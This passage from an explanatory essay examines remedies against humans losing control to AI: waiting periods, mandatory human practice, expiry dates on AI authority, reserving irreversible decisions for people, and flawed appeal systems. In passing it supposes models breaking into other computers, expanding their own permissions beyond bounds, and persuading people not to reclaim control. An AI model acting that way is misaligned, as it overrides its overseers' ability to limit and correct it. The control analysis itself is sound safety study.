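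Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay the first of the same two milestones by about two weeks and the second by about four. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had already argued that companies need to stop.

What people can learn during the wait matters more for feedback than how long it lasts. Ninety days would be enough to find out that a model often breaks into other computers, if somebody checked, but not that a model makes unfair benefits decisions, if the first appeal takes nine months to reach a tribunal. The rule applies only to using models in AI research, so public offices could still hand over as much work as before to any model already on sale.

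### Practice and expiry dates

People can take work back from AI only if some of them can still do it. One way to ensure this is to require regular practice. US airline pilots, for example, must make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days to keep flying passengers. A little practice may not be enough for harder skills. In the model by Park and colleagues, doing 20% of tasks without AI left people with less than a third of full skill.

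Practice can also shorten feedback distance. Suppose caseworkers decide a random 100 of the office's 2,000 monthly applications themselves before they see what the agents would have decided. About 3% of applications have the mismatched address, so each month's sample should contain about three, with a 95% chance of at least one. If the caseworkers know the rule, they will approve these applications, while the agents will refuse them all for the same reason. The office could then discover its mistake within a month or two instead of nine months.

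Keeping trained staff also makes it cheaper to go back. In the earlier example of hysteresis, the office would return to people only if AI cost more than 140 per case, because hiring and training added 40 to the cost of using people. If experienced caseworkers could train the others and cut that 40 to 15, the office would return to people once AI cost more than 115.

The practice costs money every year and seems wasteful whenever the AI is working well. Sahoo therefore proposes constitutionally protected budgets for this kind of capacity, which governments couldn't divert in a crisis. Even with a protected budget, the practice could become a formality, for example if managers let staff copy the AI's answers.

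An expiry date would end an AI's authority unless somebody renewed it, so the authority couldn't continue just because nobody acted. In 2001, the US Congress put expiry dates on several new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, then renewed them repeatedly. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of them to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When the powers next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let them lapse for a day and then passed a law that ended the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let the powers expire.

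The dates therefore did little until the public had new information, and then gave opponents an opportunity they might not otherwise have had. An expiry date on AI's authority over housing claims would also depend on the public getting new information. It would need an alternative to the AI as well, because a parliament that must choose between renewing the AI's authority and paying no benefits will renew it. Running the office without AI for one week each year would show legislators whether they had that alternative, though it would delay some applications.

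### Decisions that only people may make

Another approach is to let AI do most things but keep it away from decisions that people can't undo. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, argue for this because even very small risks add up over many actions. If each of N actions has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

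P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For example, if the risk is one in a million per action:

| Number of actions | Chance of at least one irreversible loss |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 5 million | 99% |

A company could truthfully describe each action as extremely safe and still expect a disaster.

Failures in AI systems are often not independent, though, since many agents run on the same model. Shared flaws make disasters rarer but larger than the formula suggests. Suppose agents fail only after a bad update, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and makes one action in a thousand fail. Each action still has a one-in-a-million risk, but the chance of any failure in a million actions is now only about 0.1%. If failures do occur, there will be about a thousand of them.

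Reserving irreversible decisions for people could make careful review practical. Anthropic estimated that about 8,000 of almost a million agent actions it examined were irreversible. Reviewing those 8,000 for ten minutes each would take about 1,300 hours, compared with about 167,000 hours for the full million.

Shu and Wei propose three boundaries:

- AI has no authority over irreversible decisions.
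- AI doesn't directly control critical resources, such as weapons, power grids, large computing clusters or privileged passwords.
- AI can't expand its own abilities or permissions faster than a small rate ε (epsilon) without outside approval.

They also define a score meant to show who is in control. For each person, institution or AI system, the score is the number of decisions multiplied by their average impact, how widely they spread, and the share that take effect and that no one can reverse in practice. They treat whoever has the highest score as being in control.

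In the model, who is in control depends on how one scores impact. Suppose agents make 2,000 benefits decisions a month, each with an impact of 1, and nobody can effectively reverse 90% of them. The agents score 1,800. A minister makes two binding decisions a month about housing rules. If each has an impact of 500, she scores 1,000 and the agents are in control, but if each has an impact of 1,000, she scores 2,000 and is in control. Shu and Wei acknowledge that researchers still need to calibrate the model for particular sectors.

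Shu and Wei's main theorem states that if all three boundaries hold at all times, control stays with a human institution. This comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the hard part is keeping the boundaries in place. Shu and Wei describe well how organisations erode them. A firm lets AI recommend actions, then carry out low-risk ones, then use more tools, then handle exceptions, and each step saves money. The theorem applies only to firms that keep the boundaries in place despite these savings.

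The proof also has a gap, because the third boundary limits how fast AI's authority grows but not how large it can become. If ε allowed monthly growth of 1% of the original level, AI's authority could double in a little over eight years and keep growing. The proof also doesn't show that an AI making enormous numbers of reversible decisions would have less control than the strongest human institution.

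Reversible decisions are a large part of the problem with drift. Every wrongful refusal in the benefits office can formally be reversed, so the agents could make all of them without crossing the first boundary. Some would still do irreversible harm, since an applicant might lose her home before the appeal. Reserving a decision for a person also doesn't ensure that the person has good information. If David Petraeus is right, a human made the final decision to strike the school in Minab.

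The boundaries are more useful as questions to ask before installing a system. Officials could ask which of the system's actions they couldn't undo, which resources it could reach, how it could gain new permissions, and who could really stop it.

### When an appeal process makes things worse

Most plans for keeping people in charge include a way to challenge AI decisions. Sahoo warns that this can backfire, which he calls "legitimacy laundering". A government sets up a register of complaints, the public is reassured because each one seems to be reviewed, and this lets the government hand still more decisions to AI. People may not notice that the reviewers are also AI systems, or that almost no complaint succeeds.

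Sahoo offers no data on how often this happens, but he reports a simulation in which remedies such as complaint registers delay an irreversible loss of human capacity without preventing it. In his text, the loss takes 15 to 20 years without these remedies and 25 to 35 with them, while one of his charts shows about 18 and 25. His equation doesn't allow capacity to recover, so neither pair of figures is good evidence, and neither is the recovery he reports for his preferred reforms.

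Robodebt also supports the warning, because officials could point to the tribunals as a safeguard even though each ruling corrected only one debt. The Federal Court, however, helped end the scheme because it could rule publicly on the method used to calculate the debts. An appeal process is therefore more likely to restrain an agency if it can change the rule as well as individual decisions, and if the agency must publish how many appeals succeed and why. An agency that wanted only to appear fair would probably resist both requirements.

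### Which ways of getting stuck remain?

The remedies cover some of the routes to lock-in much better than others:

| What prevents a return | Remedies that could help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals that won't go back | Waiting periods and human-only decisions, if every rival accepts them | How to reach and enforce an agreement |
| Lack of leverage | Expiry dates and appeals, while courts can enforce them | What people can do once a government no longer needs to obey the courts |
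| Systems that retrain on their own effects | Random samples decided by people, breakers with a fixed baseline | Who will pay for them |
| No wish to return | Measures of influence, regular periods without AI | Whether people will care about the results, or AI will persuade them not to |
| Institutions that enforce their own rules | Keeping AI from controlling weapons or expanding its own powers | Any way back once such an institution is established |

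Systems that retrain on their own effects are the easiest to deal with, because a single agency can start deciding a random sample of cases tomorrow, without waiting for other countries or for better AI.

Rivalry is harder to address because a country or company that slows down alone may fall behind. Amodei's waiting period could bind American companies, but not Chinese ones unless China agreed to something similar. Market regulators can pause a whole exchange because they have authority over everyone who trades on it, but nobody has such authority over the world's AI developers.

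The largest gap in these remedies is that none of them gives people back the influence they had as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Reporting deadlines, review requirements and expiry dates are all rules that somebody has to enforce, and a government that no longer depends on its people can repeal them. Keeping human officers in charge of weapons would help, because some of them could refuse an unlawful order. But a country that did this might have slower defences than its rivals, and countries automate their defences to avoid that.
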